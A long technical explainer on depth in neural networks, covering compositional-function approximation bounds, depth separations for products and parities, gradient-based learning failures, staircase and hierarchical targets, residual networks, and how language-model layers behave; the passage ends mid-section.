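A compositional function nests simpler functions that each take only a few inputs. The usual example has eight inputs and seven functions h of two inputs each, arranged like a knockout tournament:

f = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

If every h takes the larger of its two inputs, f is the maximum of eight numbers. If every h is the exclusive-or, f is the parity of eight bits. The seven functions can also all be different.

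Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compared what such a function costs at different depths. Suppose that each h has s derivatives, all of bounded size. Because of the curse of dimensionality, a network with one hidden layer needs of order ε<sup>−d/s</sup> neurons for a worst-case error of ε if it treats f as an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs. A deep network can copy the tree instead, giving each h its own group of neurons and each level of the tree its own hidden layer. An h with two inputs takes only of order ε<sup>−2/s</sup> neurons, and there are d − 1 of them, so the total is of order

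(d − 1) · ε<sup>−2/s</sup>

For eight inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives 100 million neurons and the second gives 700, leaving out constants. The gap closes as the functions become smoother:

| Derivatives s | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers, copying the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 |

With eight derivatives, copying the tree saves nothing at this accuracy.

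The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, but Poggio and colleagues give a version for ReLU with s = 1. They also extend it from trees to any arrangement of steps without loops. Each step then adds its own term to the number of neurons, ε^(−d/s), where d is the step's number of inputs and s its number of derivatives, so a single rough step with many inputs can dominate the total. A rough function can also need far fewer neurons if its roughness is confined to a step with one input. For example, |x² − y²| has a kink, so approximating it as a general function of two inputs with an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 neurons. But it consists of a smooth polynomial followed by the absolute value of one number, and a network that handles the two steps separately needs only about 100.

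### Why errors don't blow up

Each group of neurons only approximates its h, and its inputs from the level below are also slightly wrong. The total error stays small because the theorem limits how steep each h can be. The slopes of h along its two inputs add up to at most 1, so if both inputs are off by at most 0.1, they change its output by at most 0.1. If the group's own error is also at most 0.1, its output is off by at most 0.2 in total. The errors of successive levels therefore add instead of multiplying.

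With three levels, the total error is at most 0.3. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.1, each group has to be accurate to within 1/30, which takes 900 neurons instead of 100. The network then has 6,300 neurons, still far fewer than 100 million.

Steeper steps change this because they magnify errors. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the general bound: if each of L levels can magnify an error by K, the total error is at most L·K<sup>L−1</sup> times the error of one level. A balanced tree over d inputs has log₂ d levels, so an error that doubles at each level grows by a factor of about d. In a chain where each step adds one new input, the factor is about 2<sup>d</sup>. The sawtooth is also a chain, and each of its folds doubles any error in its input.

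### How badly do shallow networks do?

The figure of 100 million is the size a shallow network needs for the worst smooth function of eight inputs, which need not be a tree. Poggio and colleagues argue that a shallow network can't take advantage of f's tree structure, so f should be as hard for it as a general function of eight inputs. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that every shallow network for f must be large.

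Their own attempt to prove a gap does not succeed. For a family of two-step functions of d inputs, they show that a network with N neurons in one hidden layer has an error of at least order 2<sup>−N/(d−1)</sup>, while a deeper network has an error of at most order N<sup>−4/d</sup>. But the lower bound for the shallow network is much smaller than the upper bound for the deeper one. With eight inputs and 700 neurons, the bounds are about 10<sup>−30</sup> and 0.04 before constants, so the theorem does not rule out that the shallow network is more accurate.

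Under average error, one hidden layer can approximate some trees without exponential width. If the slopes of each h add up to at most 1, the slope of the whole tree is at most 1 too. If the inputs are also spread evenly over the cube, then by the theorem of Hsu and colleagues on gentle functions, one hidden layer needs a width that grows only as a power of d, with an exponent of order 100 for an error of 0.1. An exponential gap for trees therefore needs steeper steps, worst-case error, accuracy that improves as inputs are added, or a different distribution of inputs.

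### Multiplying n numbers

Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, proved an exponential gap in size between shallow and deep networks for a natural function, the product x₁x₂…x<sub>n</sub>.

Four neurons can multiply two numbers. If σ is a smooth activation function, then

σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(y − x)

is close to a multiple of xy when x and y are small. A tree of such units multiplies n numbers with at most 4n neurons. A single hidden layer can do it by the same trick, adding up σ(±x₁ ± x₂ … ± x<sub>n</sub>) over all 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of signs, with a minus in front when the number of minus signs is odd. All the terms of degree up to n cancel except the product.

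A single hidden layer needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> neurons to compute the product of n inputs if the same number of neurons must suffice for every accuracy. Differentiating the product with respect to a subset of the inputs leaves the product of the others. There are 2<sup>n</sup> subsets, and none of the resulting products is a weighted sum of the rest. Differentiating a neuron with respect to the same subset produces a factor equal to the product of its weights on those inputs. With fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> neurons, the factors for some subset would be a weighted sum of those for the others, and Rolnick and Tegmark show that the same would then hold for the products, which is a contradiction. For 20 inputs, one hidden layer needs exactly 1,048,576 neurons, while a deep network needs at most 80.

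The exact count requires an activation whose expansion in powers of t has no missing terms up to degree 2n. ReLU has no such expansion, and a ReLU network always needs more neurons as the required error shrinks. The shallow construction also has a precision problem, because it is accurate only for small inputs and so has to shrink them and enlarge the output to compensate. If it shrinks 20 inputs tenfold, it has to multiply its output by 10<sup>20</sup>, whereas a deep network can correct the product of each pair of numbers separately, multiplying each by 100.

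With k hidden layers, a network can multiply the inputs in groups of n<sup>1/k</sup>. For 1,024 inputs, this takes 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in two layers, 5,456 in five and 4,092 in ten, nearly the same sizes as the AND/OR circuits for parity. The sizes are similar because the parity of bits written as 1 and −1 is their product. Håstad's theorem on parity doesn't carry over to ReLU neurons, so a small shallow ReLU network for the product wouldn't contradict it, although Poggio and colleagues argue that it would seem to.

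Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no network with k layers can do much better than this grouping, and that the number of neurons must therefore grow exponentially in n<sup>1/k</sup>. If so, keeping each layer to about a thousand neurons would take about log₁₀ n layers, or three for a thousand inputs.

The conjecture is about arbitrarily high accuracy. At a fixed accuracy, the grouping is far from optimal for some inputs. If 1,024 numbers all lie between ½ and 1, the first hidden layer can approximate the logarithm of each number, and the second can approximate the exponential of the sum of those logarithms. If the layers approximate both curves with straight segments, about 187,000 neurons are enough to get within 1% of the product, while the grouping needs 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in two layers.

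Rolnick and Tegmark also trained networks to multiply 20 numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 2. The width needed for a good fit fell rapidly with depth, as their formula predicts, and ReLU networks behaved similarly. But the test is awkward because the average product is 1 while half of all products are below about 0.003, so the average error depends mostly on a few unusually large products.

The gap in size between shallow and deep networks is much smaller for powers of a single number. Computing x<sup>1000</sup> takes 1,001 neurons in one hidden layer and at most 70 in a deep network that squares repeatedly. A function of many inputs doesn't necessarily benefit from depth, even if it is compositional. For example, a network can add d numbers without any hidden layer.

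### How many examples nested functions take

Fewer neurons matter in practice mainly if the network can also get by with fewer examples. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied how well a network can recover a function from m noisy measurements of it. For an arbitrary function of d inputs with s derivatives, the best possible mean squared error shrinks like m<sup>−2s/(2s+d)</sup>. For nested functions, he proved that d gives way to t, the number of inputs of each step. (If some steps are rougher than others, the slowest one sets the rate.)

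For the eight-input tree with s = 1, the mean squared error shrinks like m<sup>−1/2</sup> instead of m<sup>−1/5</sup>. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples instead of 10 billion. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can improve on this rate for every such function.

Schmidt-Hieber's guarantee for networks includes a factor of (log m)³, which is about 780 for m = 10,000 examples, though he suspects that the factor comes from the proof. *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*, by Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, later revised the number of layers that the theorem requires. The revised formula calls for at least 90 hidden layers for the eight-input tree with 10,000 examples, although the tree has only three levels. The other layers are used to multiply numbers accurately.

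Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelets, a standard method that adds up fixed building blocks. For functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x<sub>d</sub>), wavelets suffer from the curse of dimensionality but networks don't. This advantage comes from neurons that adapt to the data rather than from depth, since one hidden layer can approximate these functions with a piecewise linear function of the sum.

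Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in a published discussion of the paper, doubted that the theorem explains much about real networks. The theorem assumes that most weights are zero, but they found no such sparsity in the large layers of VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 143 million weights trained on 1.2 million pictures. The proof also requires about d<sup>d</sup> examples for a sum of d one-variable functions, which is 17 million for eight inputs. Finally, the theorem assumes that training comes close to the smallest possible error. In their experiment with 500 inputs, ordinary training of networks with one, two or three hidden layers easily learned one function of a single weighted sum but hardly learned another, although the theory treats the two alike.

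Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Rejoinder*, showed that the dependence on d for such sums can be linear. He also pointed to a result by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer that very deep networks reach the same rate without sparsity, though he noted that these look quite different from the networks people use. He conceded that his theorem shifts the difficulty to how close training gets to the smallest error. Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, also do without sparsity in the weights. They limit the overall size of the weights instead of the number that aren't zero, and still obtain bounds that avoid the curse of dimensionality for nested functions.

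### Is the world compositional?

Depth helps only if the functions people care about can be broken into small steps. One argument that they can comes from physics. Particles make up atoms, atoms make up molecules, and at each scale things interact mostly with their neighbours. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that this might explain why natural target functions are compositional.

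Poggio and colleagues found the argument unsatisfactory. In their sense, only a function of an image can be compositional, not the image itself. The average brightness of a photograph is a simple sum, while deciding whether it shows a wolf may take many steps. Local rules also don't guarantee simple behaviour. In the Game of Life, each cell follows a rule about its immediate neighbours, yet the grid can carry out any computation. They conjectured instead, without testing the idea, that the brain's local wiring shapes which questions people ask, and hence which functions people want networks to learn.

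One experiment tested locality on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network, whose neurons each read a small patch of the layer below, clearly beat fully connected networks with one and with four hidden layers. It won even when neurons at different positions didn't share weights, as they normally do in such networks. The small patches therefore mattered more than weight sharing, and adding depth to the fully connected networks did not close the gap. This result fits the theory, but it comes from one dataset and does not show that the task itself has a tree structure.

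The evidence for language is more indirect. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that each word depends on only a few earlier ones. But identifying which words matter for a prediction may require reading all the earlier words.

### Everything computable qualifies

Danhofer and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't depend on physics or language. They call a function compositionally sparse if it consists of at most polynomially many steps, each taking a bounded number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property, and conclude that nearly all learning problems must have it too.

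Poggio's 2025 paper, which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, rounds numbers to a fixed number of binary digits, so that a program becomes a Boolean circuit whose gates each take at most three bits as input. A few neurons can compute each gate exactly. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is a AND b, and 1 − a is NOT a. Since the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, no error builds up, however deep the circuit is.

The theorem is correct, but the class of compositionally sparse functions is so broad that membership explains little. By Shannon's counting argument, almost all functions lie outside it, but nobody could compute those quickly anyway. Recognising a wolf and encrypting a message are both in the class simply because they can be computed in reasonable time. Danhofer and colleagues point out that, if secure cryptography exists, a 1986 theorem of Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali implies that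 no efficient method can learn every compositionally sparse function from examples. Compositional sparsity therefore can't separate the tasks that networks learn from those they don't.

The theorem also doesn't show that depth is necessary. It gives only an upper limit on the size of a deep network, whose depth may grow with the running time of the program. Showing that shallower networks must be larger requires a separate lower bound. Poggio calls depth that matches a function's structure a "mathematical necessity" for representing compositionally sparse functions efficiently, but addition is a counterexample.

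Some natural functions also have a structure that one hidden layer can use. Barron's functions are one example. Another is the multi-index model, which Danhofer and colleagues discuss as a rival explanation. It assumes that the output depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. If two weighted sums of 784 pixels determine the answer, the problem counts as a two-input problem when we estimate how many neurons it needs, because a single layer can both compute the sums and approximate the function of them.

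### Finding the tree

Even if a small tree exists, it still has to be found, and the approximation theorem doesn't specify which arrangement of inputs is right. Eight inputs can be arranged in a balanced binary tree in 315 essentially different ways, and sixteen inputs in 638,512,875.

The network doesn't need to match the tree exactly, as long as its connections include the tree's. For eight inputs and groups of 100 neurons, a tree-shaped network has about 61,000 weights between neurons, and a fully connected network of the same size has about 103,000. The fully connected network contains all 315 trees, so it can represent the right one with only about 70% more weights. But training then has to set the unnecessary weights close to zero or find some other solution. A function can also have several trees, and Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions which of them a network learns and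 whether ordinary training finds any.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested this on small networks that draw a picture by computing the colour at each position. They used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where users evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The evolved networks behind these pictures often have reusable parts, such as one that makes a skull symmetrical, so a compositional solution was known to exist. Ordinary training reproduced the pictures closely but didn't find such a solution.

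Do and colleagues then repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which recovered some of the structure. To score a network, they changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. For each of three pictures, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly when they added or removed layers. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures.

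The score measures how robust a picture is to small changes in the weights, which is not quite the same as whether it is built from small steps. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the compositional argument, in which extra layers do no harm because a deeper network contains the shallower one.

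## Can training find the functions that depth makes cheap?

Twenty neurons in ten layers can compute the parity of 1,024 bits if someone sets their weights by hand. Training has to reach such weights from a random start, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient, a list of how fast the average error changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. Training can find a small deep solution only if the gradients along the way lead towards it.

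### Parity gives no direction

Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the d input bits, which gives 2<sup>d</sup> candidates. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, picked one at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is more than enough to represent any of them. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

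This is because the gradient is almost the same for every candidate parity. The target affects the gradient for each weight only through its correlation with how the output responds to that weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. As a result, the squared correlations with all 2<sup>d</sup> parities add up to at most a fixed amount, and the correlation with a typical parity is tiny. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient across the candidates is at most G²/2<sup>d</sup>, where G measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. The gradient typically differs from its average by at most G/33,000 for 30 bits and G/10<sup>15</sup> for 100 bits.

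This bound holds for any architecture, so extra layers don't help. The examples do contain enough information, since solving a system of linear equations identifies the right bits from a number of examples proportional to d.

But the bound concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, and SGD uses only a few at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs, so similar average gradients don't prove that SGD must fail. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed networks on which SGD learns any parity, but these networks have contrived connections and starting weights that make them imitate another algorithm.

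The argument also requires the parity to be unknown. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that training can fail even when the target is known to be the parity of all the bits. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained from random starting weights by gradient descent with a little random noise at each step. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits with only k + 1 neurons. But the on-off pattern of a neuron with random weights has a correlation with the parity that is, on average, exponentially small in k, so the noise drowns out the gradient and the weights change at random. A neuron that weights all k bits equally would receive a much larger gradient, but random weights almost never come close to that.

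The constants in their theorem are very loose. For 2,000 inputs, 2,000 neurons, noise of standard deviation 1 and 1,000 steps, the theorem applies only to parities of at least 1,708 bits, but in the experiment training already failed at 30 bits.

### Shallow networks as a test

Parity is hard to learn, but a wide shallow network can represent it easily. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies targets that need depth, including one based on the Cantor set. The construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples lie in the remaining pieces and negative ones in the gaps. A network of width 10 with 2n hidden layers can separate them by repeated folding, as in the sawtooth. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 neurons,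 which is more than a million for 20 rounds.

How well a shallower network can do depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. Suppose there are five rounds and half of the examples are negative. If the negative examples are spread evenly over the rounds, a network that checks only the first two rounds is right on 70% of the examples. If they all lie in the gaps of the last round, even a network that checks the first four is right on only 50%, the same as guessing.

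In the second case, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that training a deep network is likely to fail at the start. After many rounds, the total length of the remaining pieces is so small that a network with random weights probably has no kink inside any of them, so it is a straight line on each piece. The positive examples on both sides of a gap then balance the negative ones in the middle, and the gradient is exactly zero. For a network of width 100 with nine hidden layers, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of this from 45 rounds on.

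Their evidence that training can succeed comes only from experiments. They trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, a wide enough deep network reached almost zero error, and deeper networks beat shallower ones. As more of the negative examples moved to the finest gaps, the accuracy of the best deep network dropped sharply. The pattern held for most of the fractals they tried, but not for the Sierpinski triangle when the networks were wide.

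They conjectured that if shallow networks can do no better than guess at a function, gradient-based training of deep networks will fail on it too. Two years later, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021). At typical starting weights, the way a deep network's output responds to a small change in any one weight is a fairly smooth function of the input, which a network with two hidden layers can approximate. So if the target function has almost no correlation with anything that two hidden layers can compute, it has almost none with these responses, and the gradient is nearly zero.

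Gradient descent therefore can't learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, even with a network deep enough to represent it. The proof assumes a fixed number of inputs, exact gradients and smooth activations. It doesn't cover the functions of Eldan and Shamir or Daniely's sine, which shallow networks seem able to approximate slightly better than a constant does. But shallow networks approximate Safran's tents in tiny cubes almost no better than a constant does, so if the conjecture is true in general, gradient descent can't learn those either.

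Training can fail to find a function even when a shallow network can approximate it. For example, one hidden layer can compute parity exactly, but training still doesn't find it. A target that deep networks can learn therefore needs both a rough shallow approximation and simple parts that can be built up into complicated ones.

### Staircases

With bits written as 1 and −1, a parity is a product of inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the single product x₁x₂…x₁₀ with the staircase function

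x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

They trained the same five-layer ReLU network, with 30 inputs, width 40 and skip connections, on both functions. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length. It learned nothing about the single product, although that product is the staircase's last term.

The shorter terms narrow the search. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30, and for the single product, a partly right choice is no more correlated with the target than a wrong one. In the staircase, x₁ is correlated with the target on its own. Once the network has found x₁, it only has to try multiplying it by each of the other 29 inputs to find x₁x₂, and so on. Finding all ten terms this way means testing at most 255 candidates.

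Abbe and colleagues proved that a network trained one layer at a time can learn any function with the staircase property. A function has this property if each of its products of two or more inputs contains another of its products with exactly one input fewer. Each neuron in their network squares a weighted sum. Since x² = 1 for inputs of 1 and −1, (x₁ + x₂)² equals 2 + 2x₁x₂. The next layer can then combine x₁x₂ with x₃ in the same way to get x₁x₂x₃.

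### Doubling the length with every layer

A staircase adds one input per step, so a product of d inputs takes about d steps. In July 2026 Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, used targets in which each step doubles the length. For eight inputs, their deep quadratic function is

f = (1/√3) · [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ]

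The factors give each level of products the same weight, so each level contributes a third of the mean square of f, which is 1. In general the inputs can pair up in any order, and the algorithm isn't given the order in advance.

Each layer of the learning network receives the original inputs together with the products that the previous layer kept. It multiplies them in pairs and fits one output weight at a time to the target. If a product doesn't occur in the target, its weight comes out close to zero and the algorithm sets it to exactly zero. If the same product arises twice, the first copy already accounts for its share of the target and the second gets a weight of zero too. For eight inputs:

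| Layer | What it receives | Pairs to test | New products it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 inputs | 28 | 4 products of two inputs |
| 2 | 8 inputs, 4 products | 66 | 2 products of four |
| 3 | 8 inputs, 6 products | 91 | the product of all eight |

The theorem allows one more layer than this, for a total of log₂ d + 1. With 1,024 inputs there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible products, but the algorithm has to test only about two million candidates at each of the eleven layers. The number of examples is also polynomial in d, but the paper's formula requires on the order of d<sup>10</sup> per layer, ignoring logarithms, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for 1,024 inputs. That figure comes from the proof, and the algorithm might succeed with far fewer.

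### Why shallow networks miss the long products

The second half of the theorem covers networks with any fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial width. Under conditions on their weights and activations, they have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on these functions once d is large enough, compared with 1 for always outputting zero. Most earlier proofs comparing what networks of different depths can learn stopped at two hidden layers.

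The proof approximates the shallow network by a low-degree polynomial. When all combinations of 1 and −1 are equally likely, different products of inputs are uncorrelated, so the mean squared difference between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. At least a third of the mean square of f comes from products of √d or more inputs. A polynomial of degree below √d contains none of these products, so its mean squared error is at least ⅓.

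The proof must still show that the network is close to such a polynomial. Ren, Wang and Lee do this by replacing each activation function with a polynomial that approximates it closely over an interval. If the weights are small and the activation is smooth, a neuron's weighted sum is rarely far from its average, so a low-degree polynomial on a short interval is enough. The degrees of successive layers multiply, but with a fixed number of layers the product grows only as a power of log d, far below √d.

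Polynomials grow very quickly outside their chosen intervals, so a rare large value in an early layer can become far larger in later ones. Ren, Wang and Lee therefore choose the intervals from the last layer backwards. They make each earlier interval wide enough that values rarely leave it, which keeps the expected error small even though a single error could be large.

The limit on the weights creates the gap. A single neuron with a cosine activation and weights of π/2 computes the product of any set of inputs, because flipping one input changes the angle by π and so reverses the sign. Ren, Wang and Lee use such neurons to turn their trained network into a more standard one with log₂ d + 3 hidden layers. But seven of these neurons in one hidden layer compute the eight-input function exactly, and d − 1 are enough for d inputs. The cosine is smooth, so this shallow network breaks only the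 condition on the weights. Its weight matrix can lengthen a vector by a factor of order √d, whereas the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer whose factor is less than d<sup>1/512</sup>. Even a factor of 2 is within that limit only if there are more than 2<sup>512</sup> inputs.

The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU has a kink. A hidden layer of 24 ReLU neurons computes the eight-input function exactly, using the same zigzags as for parity.

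So the result separates deep networks from shallow ones with small weights. This restriction has some basis in practice, since the usual random starting weights lengthen their input only by a constant factor, and training would have to change a shallow network's weights a great deal to reach the cosine solution. But the theorem doesn't show that training can't do so. The upper bound doesn't cover ordinary training either, because the network multiplies its inputs directly, and the training procedure discards small weights and trains each layer once, in order. Ren, Wang and Lee say the result has yet to be extended to training all layers together.

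### Hierarchies in the data

A second result from 2026 has a similar structure but uses more natural data. In a random hierarchy model, one of m rules expands a label into a short string of s symbols, each symbol expands in the same way, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the final string and has to recover the label. Earlier researchers had conjectured from experiments that a deep network needs about m<sup>L</sup> examples and a shallow one about m to the power s<sup>L</sup>. With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, that is about a thousand examples for the deep network and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> for the shallow one.

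Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved the first half in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026). Two strings that come from the same symbol carry the same information about the label, so a layer that learns to predict the label from short strings represents them alike. The next layer then has the same problem with one level fewer. The proof is for a convolutional network trained one layer at a time, with connections that match the tree of expansions, so training doesn't have to discover the tree. The claim about shallow networks is still a conjecture.

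In both results, the final answer must be correlated with its simplest parts, or the first layer would have nothing to learn from. Intermediate labels can help when the final answer lacks this correlation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute the parity of the slopes in a set of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. Training on the final answer alone became slower as k grew, until it made no progress. Training that also used the slope of each line learned much faster, and they ran it for 2,500 steps instead of 20,000.

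Daniely (2026) proved a version of this idea in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*. In this setting, each example comes with many labels, such as "curved line", "leaf" and "tree", and each label is a simple function of the input or of simpler labels. Residual networks trained layer by layer learn all the labels efficiently, without information about which ones are simple. The number of levels in the hierarchy can be polynomial in the number of inputs, so the hierarchy can contain any computation that a polynomial-size circuit performs, including cryptographic ones that nobody could learn from final answers alone.

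This requires someone to provide the intermediate labels. Daniely argues that people do so all the time, such as in the wide variety of text and captions on the internet, but he concedes that an example usually comes with only one of its correct labels, while the theorem assumes all of them.

### When more layers made training worse

These theorems apply to training one layer at a time. Ordinary training adjusts all the layers at once, which is harder in deep networks because the gradient for an early layer is a product with one factor for every later layer. The slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼, so with weights of about 1, a gradient passed back through 20 sigmoid layers shrinks to less than a trillionth of its size, and the early layers hardly change. If the factors are larger than 1, the gradient explodes instead. By 2015, carefully scaled starting weights and normalization layers, which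 rescale the numbers between layers, had largely solved the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients.

Deeper networks still didn't train well. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network with 56 layers (55 of them hidden) had a higher error than one with 20 (19 hidden), even on the training examples. Overfitting can't explain this, because it lowers the error on the training examples. The deeper network could also represent a solution at least as good as the shallower one's, by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but training didn't find such a solution.

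Kaiming He and colleagues checked that the gradients were a healthy size and trained for three times as long, but the problem remained. They suspected that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but did not establish the cause.

Their repair was the residual connection, which makes every block of two or three layers output F(x) + x instead of F(x), where x is the block's input. Doing nothing becomes easy, since all the weights of F can shrink to zero, while a plain block has to find weights that reproduce x exactly. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of validation images that each network got wrong was:

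| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The two networks in each row have the same number of weights. At 18 layers, the shortcut connections made training faster but the network hardly more accurate. With the connections, the 34-layer network was more accurate than the 18-layer one, whereas without them it was less accurate. The accuracy of residual networks continued to improve as depth increased to 152 layers.

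Residual connections fix training's failure to use layers that could at least do no harm, but they don't remove the obstacle that parity presents. The bound on the gradients holds for any architecture, and the network that learned nothing about x₁x₂…x₁₀ was a residual network.

Very deep networks still brought no further gain on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. The error on new images fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, but rose to 7.93% with 1,202, although the largest network's training error was below 0.1%. He and colleagues blamed overfitting, since that network had 19.4 million weights for 50,000 training images. They also measured each layer's contribution to the signal and found that it tended to be smaller in deeper residual networks.

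## Do trained networks use their depth?

Kaiming He and colleagues found that the more layers a residual network has, the less each one changes the signal. The same is true of language models, so it isn't obvious what all their layers are for.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state (the attention step) and also adds the output of a small network with one hidden layer. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. An 80-layer transformer therefore has 80 hidden layers in the sense used so far, plus 80 attention steps.

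### Composing, refining or averaging

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three accounts of what these layers do:

- Composition: each layer builds new features out of the ones below, as in the picture of edges, parts and objects.
- Smooth refinement: the layers move the hidden state along a smooth path, and more layers mean finer steps.
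- Averaging: each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the same correction, and the errors partly cancel.

If layers compose, the hidden states of simple inputs should stop changing early, and a deeper model should match a shallower one in its early layers, then compute something new in its later layers. If layers refine or average, each layer should do less as the number of layers grows.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the hidden state in Pythia-410m, a small open model with 24 layers. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, each layer in between turned it by about 26°. The hidden states of the other 0.4% of tokens stopped changing early, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the hidden state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.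 These results are evidence against composition.

The researchers compared neighbouring layers to tell refinement from averaging. If the hidden states follow a smooth path, neighbouring layers should push in nearly the same direction, but in the language models the directions were almost unrelated. The researchers also trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When the large network repeated the same layer, so that its hidden states followed a smooth path, the error due to limited depth eventually fell as 1/L³, where L is the number of layers in the small network. The error fell as 1/L when the large network's layers were independent of one another.

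A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and averaging explains why the part that depends on depth falls roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The average of L independent errors shrinks like 1/√L, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error. A fit to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the exponent of 1 in 1/L. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves this part of the loss. In the network for x², by contrast, one extra layer cut the error by a factor of four.

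The exponent alone is not conclusive, because the imitation networks also showed 1/L on a smooth path when training had not finished, and the fit to real models has seven adjustable numbers. Liu and colleagues accept that groups of layers may still do different jobs, which would be a weaker form of composition. They gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the name, and restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer, Seattle. An early group of layers seemed to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to pick out the city. If so, adding layers would enlarge the groups without adding steps.

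Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that successive residual layers refine estimates of the same features instead of computing new ones. Other researchers described a residual network as a collection of shallower networks. The signal can pass through each block or around it, so 50 blocks give 2<sup>50</sup> paths, most of which go through about 25 blocks. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, showed that the paths that matter most are short at first and get longer during training, so training makes some use of the extra depth.

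### Skipping layers

Another way to find out what a layer does is to skip it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, with and without one of its layers and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. They did this mostly on ten school mathematics problems.

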